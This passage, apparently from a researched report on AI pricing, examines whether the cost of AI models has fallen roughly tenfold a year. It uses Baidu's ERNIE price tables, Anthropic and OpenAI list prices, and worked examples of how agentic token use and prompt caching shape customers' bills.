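Prices per token may also understate savings. In the FrontierMath example, the price per token rose but the cost of the task fell, because the newer model needed far fewer tokens. Zhu tried to measure prices per completed task and could not establish a decline. But Zhu had only a single measurement of token counts, from mid-2026, and had to apply it to earlier months, so this result is weak evidence for or against a decline.

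*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) compares GPT-5.6 Luna, a budget OpenAI model from July 2026, with GPT-5.5, the company's flagship from eleven weeks earlier. Luna cost 80% less per token. It did better on 7 of 10 benchmarks of professional and agentic work (tasks where the model acts over many steps), but worse on 14 of 23 benchmarks overall, and it was much worse at recalling details from long documents. So the price fell for customers who need only what Luna does well. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 2,000 in a year, but a comparison over eleven weeks is weak evidence of an annual rate.

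The best support for Li's pace is Epoch AI's newest analysis, in which David Roodman and Lynette Bye wrote in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, or by 92%. Zhu describes a 2026 study by Emberson and Roodman that reached the same figure by measuring the cost of completing tasks, across different models and amounts of reasoning. The cost of a task is closer to what customers care about than the price per token, and the 2026 study includes the reasoning models missing from Epoch's 2025 study.

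However, the 13-fold rate is an average since 2023, so it includes the steep falls before Li's speech. If prices fell 50-fold a year for two years and then 2.2-fold a year for another year and a half, the average would still be about 13-fold a year. The figure is therefore consistent with either a continuation of Li's pace after February 2025 or a sharp slowdown like the one in Zhu's data.

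## Have the prices that users pay fallen as fast?

Customers buy particular models, and many switch when a newer one comes out, so what they pay can change at a different rate from the price of a fixed level of ability. Baidu's list prices have fallen by much less than 90% a year since Li's speech, and most of the fall came in the first three months.

### Baidu's prices after the speech

People who only chat with ERNIE Bot got the largest price cut. Fortune (2025) reported that Baidu made every tier of the service free on 16 March 2025, ahead of the April date it had announced.

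Businesses pay by the token. Baidu launched two models for them that same day, the flagship ERNIE 4.5 and the reasoning model X1. Six weeks later it released Turbo versions, priced 80% lower for ERNIE 4.5 and 50% lower for X1, according to Chang and Chen in *Baidu cuts AI costs, takes swipe at DeepSeek's 'slow and expensive' model*.

| Date | Model | Input (yuan per million tokens) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
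| March 2025 | ERNIE 4.5 | 4 | 16 |
| March 2025 | ERNIE X1 | 2 | 8 |
| April 2025 | ERNIE 4.5 Turbo | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| April 2025 | ERNIE X1 Turbo | 1 | 4 |
| November 2025 | ERNIE 5.0 | about 6 | about 24 |
| May 2026 | ERNIE 5.1 | about 4 | about 18 |
| November 2026 | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, peak hours | 2 | 8 |
| November 2026 | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, off-peak | 1 | 4 |

The March 2025 prices are calculated from the size of the April cuts, and they match the dollar prices in LLM Reference's *Baidu Qianfan Models*, a listing on a price-comparison site. The figures for ERNIE 5.0 and 5.1 are converted from that site's dollar prices. The November 2026 prices come from TMTPost's *百度文心5.5 Flash Preview发布，总参数2800亿，支持100万token上下文*, which also reports that Baidu was temporarily charging half those prices.

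Baidu's flagship has not become cheaper. ERNIE 5.1 cost the same for input as ERNIE 4.5 had 14 months earlier, and about 12% more for output. At Li's pace, the input price would have dropped from 4 yuan to about 0.3.

Among the cheaper models, whether the price fell depends on which models and rates are compared. From ERNIE 4.5 to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, the peak price halved in 20 months, a fall of 34% a year. The fall is 56% a year at the off-peak price, and 71% if the temporary discount is also applied. But a customer who had moved to ERNIE 4.5 Turbo in April 2025 would pay 2.5 times as much for the new model at peak hours, and would save money only by using it off-peak with the discount.

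Baidu still charged the same price in yuan for ERNIE 4.5 Turbo after ERNIE 5.1 came out in May 2026. If ERNIE 4.5 Turbo was at least as good as the ordinary ERNIE 4.5, as Baidu said, Baidu's price for that level of ability fell by 80% in six weeks and then stayed the same for a year. Li told developers that "the essence of innovation is the lowering of cost" when he announced the cut, according to Jiang's *Baidu offers new AI models with enhanced features*.

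The later models can do more, so customers may have gained even where the price stayed flat. ERNIE 5.0 works with images, audio and video as well as text. Baidu reported that the model matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on several visual tests, but it ranked behind two Chinese rivals, Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2-Thinking, on a leaderboard of users' preferences, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Baidu’s Multimodal Bids*. ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview accepts a million tokens at once, about eight times as many as ERNIE 4.5 Turbo. It also ranked second among open-weight models on a web-development leaderboard, according to Ziniu News' *2800 亿参数、140 亿激活，文心 5.5 Flash Preview 正式开源* (2026). None of these results compares the 2025 and 2026 models on a common scale, so they can't show how fast the price of a given level of ability fell.

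Part of the recent decline comes from Baidu selling smaller models. ERNIE 5.0 uses up to 72 billion parameters for each token, ERNIE 5.1 uses half as many, according to LLM Reference, and ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview uses 14 billion. Output prices fell from about 24 yuan to 18 and then to 8 across the three models. Baidu released the Flash model's weights on 24 November 2026 under a licence that lets anyone host it commercially, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026). Competition between hosts may therefore push its price lower.

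Some Chinese AI companies raised prices in 2026. The Wire China reported that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had each announced several increases for AI services since late March, and that Tencent's HY2.0 Instruct model had become as much as four times more expensive. According to TrendForce, Zhipu raised the price of its most advanced models by at least 8% when it launched GLM-5.1, after raising the price of its coding subscription by 30% in February. Rising demand is the most likely cause. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

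### The newest models and the cheapest ones

American developers have often kept the same price from one version of a model to the next. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a mid-sized model that Anthropic released two weeks after Li's speech, cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Anthropic's price lists show the same prices for its successors, Sonnet 4 in July 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in October 2025.

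The smallest line, Haiku, became more expensive. Haiku 3 cost $0.25 for input and $1.25 for output, Haiku 3.5 cost $0.80 and $4, and Haiku 4.5 cost $1 and $5. Each version was more capable than the last, but a customer who always switched to the newest Haiku eventually paid four times as much per token.

Opus 3 and Opus 4, from Anthropic's largest line of models, both cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Anthropic cut those prices by two-thirds, to $5 and $25, with Opus 4.5 in November 2025. By August 2026, though, its most capable model was Fable 5 rather than an Opus model, and it advertised Opus 5 as costing half as much as Fable 5, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026).

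Michael Watkins, a professor at the business school IMD, argues that the price of frontier models "does not fall; it resets". In *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up* (Watkins, 2026), he compares AI models to cars, where last year's model is cheaper than this year's. The Opus cut shows that this isn't always true, since a developer can make its flagship cheaper. But in August 2026, the best Claude model cost twice as much as Opus.

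Customers can save money by switching to a cheaper, weaker model. In November 2026 the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis compared two Meta models in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...*. Muse Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task as Muse Wonder, and scored 36 on the firm's index of ability against Wonder's 44. A customer who can accept the lower score therefore saves about 98%. That saving comes from choosing between two models at a single point in time, so it is little evidence of how fast either model's price is falling.

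In June 2026, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said the cryptocurrency exchange had halved its AI spending by moving more of its employees to two Chinese model families, Kimi and GLM (Fortune, 2026). Ars Technica described American developers as cutting prices to keep customers like Coinbase. It reported that OpenAI had reduced the price of its budget model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in a single cut, which is most of the annual fall of more than 90% that Li claimed.

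### How a bill rises while tokens get cheaper

A customer's bill is a product of three numbers:

bill = price per token × tokens per task × number of tasks

Suppose the price per token falls tenfold, as Li described, and a company replaces a chatbot with an agent. The agent works in many steps, so each task takes 20 times as many tokens. Employees like the agent and give it five times as many tasks.

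| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 | a tenth |
| Tokens per task | 10,000 | 200,000 | 20 times |
| Cost per task | $0.10 | $0.20 | 2 times |
| Tasks per month | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 times |
| Monthly bill | $100 | $1,000 | 10 times |

The company's bill rises tenfold because the average task costs twice as much and the company runs five times as many tasks. The company chose that extra use and presumably values it. Most spending figures combine the two effects, which makes them easy to confuse.

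Tasks use many more tokens when agents do them. The research firm Gartner estimates that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens as a standard chatbot exchange, according to Watkins. He also describes an April 2026 study of eight frontier models on a software-engineering benchmark, in which coding agents used roughly a thousand times as many tokens as a chat request. Token use for the same task varied by up to 30-fold between runs, and the models' predictions of their own token use were too low. A tenfold fall in the price per token would offset the middle of Gartner's range but fall far short of offsetting a thousandfold increase in tokens.

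Most of the cost in that study came from input that agents sent repeatedly. At each step, an agent usually sends the model everything it has read and written so far. If each step adds *k* tokens, then after *n* steps the agent has sent

*k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

input tokens in total. With 2,000 new tokens per step, a job of 50 steps involves 100,000 different tokens but 2.55 million tokens of input. Doubling the number of steps would roughly quadruple the total.

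Providers reduce this cost by storing input they have already processed and charging less to reuse it. In July 2025, Anthropic's list price for Sonnet 4 was $3 per million tokens of ordinary input, $3.75 when it stored the input and $0.30 when it reused stored input. Input for the 50-step job would cost $7.65 without storage and about $1.11 with it. Multiplying an agent's token count by the ordinary list price can therefore overstate its bill several times over.

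Comparing an agent with a chatbot also means comparing different products, since fixing a bug is a bigger job than answering a question about it. The MIT benchmark study kept the tasks the same and still found that the best available model became several times more expensive to run each year. The number of tokens needed to reach a given score can fall, though, as it did on FrontierMath between o4-mini and GPT-5.2.

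AI use can grow quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. The median researcher's daily use was worth almost nothing in February, about $150 in June and about $600 in late August, according to software developer Willison's (2026) description of OpenAI's chart. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* later gave a figure of $2,400 for October.

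Researchers at OpenAI do not pay these bills, so they have less reason than a customer to economise. The figures also do not show how much of the increase came from more tasks, larger tasks or a switch to more expensive models. Willison guessed that the jump in late July came when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra, which could have affected all three.

Uber's AI spending rose mostly because its engineers used more AI. It spent its 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 engineers adopted a coding agent that cost $500 to $2,000 per person each month, according to Watkins. That comes to between $2.5 million and $10 million a month. Peter Steinberger, the creator of the agent software OpenClaw, ran up a bill of $1.3 million in a month for 100 coding agents, or about $13,000 each. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*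 put the bill at $300,000 with changes to how the agents ran, a saving of 77%.

### What happened to serving costs

Providers rarely publish what they spend to produce a token, but Epoch AI has published related estimates. In November 2026, it estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing capacity of AI chips had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

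This ratio does not measure the cost of a fixed level of ability. It excludes prices, so it would stay the same if chips became twice as expensive. It also does not track the cheapest model that reaches a given score. A company that replaces a large model with a small one of equal ability saves money even if its chips run no more efficiently.

A rough cost estimate also requires the price of computing. Epoch puts the yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar at a factor of 1.49. Combined with the factor of 1.8, this would give about 2.6 times as much agent work per dollar of chips, a 62% fall in cost. To reach Li's 90%, providers would need to cut the cost by another factor of almost 4 with models that do the same work using fewer parameters or tokens.

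Better chips do not help a host much if they become more expensive to rent, as they did in China. Alibaba Cloud said in March 2026 that it would charge 5% to 34% more for its Zhenwu 810E computing cards (Cheng, 2026, *Cloud providers seen pushing up AI service rates*). Baidu raised its AI computing prices by about 5% to 30% from 18 April, according to TrendForce. Alibaba attributed its increase to demand and supply-chain costs. Memory has become a larger part of those costs, rising from 52% of AI chip component costs in early 2024 to 63%, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Analysts cited by Caixin Global (2026) expected inference prices to stay high until hardware supplies increased.

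Efficiency gains can still outweigh a higher rent. If a host pays 34% more per hour for a machine but gets 1.8 times as many tokens from it, each token costs about a quarter less. Baidu reported such a gain for its own Kunlun P800 chip in November 2026, after an automated research system spent a week improving the software. According to Leiphone's *低调追赶的文心，一口气打出了快、省、开源三张牌*, the chip generated text at more than six times the original speed in one test, but throughput, which matters more for cost, rose by only 34% in another test. That throughput gain would make each token 25% cheaper if the machine's hourly cost stayed the same.

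Rent increases of up to 34% are also too small to explain why Tencent made one of its models as much as four times more expensive. More likely, Chinese companies were rebuilding the profit margins they had given up in the 2024 price war. TrendForce described the sector as turning towards revenue after years of heavy investment. If so, prices could rise even while the cost of serving customers fell.
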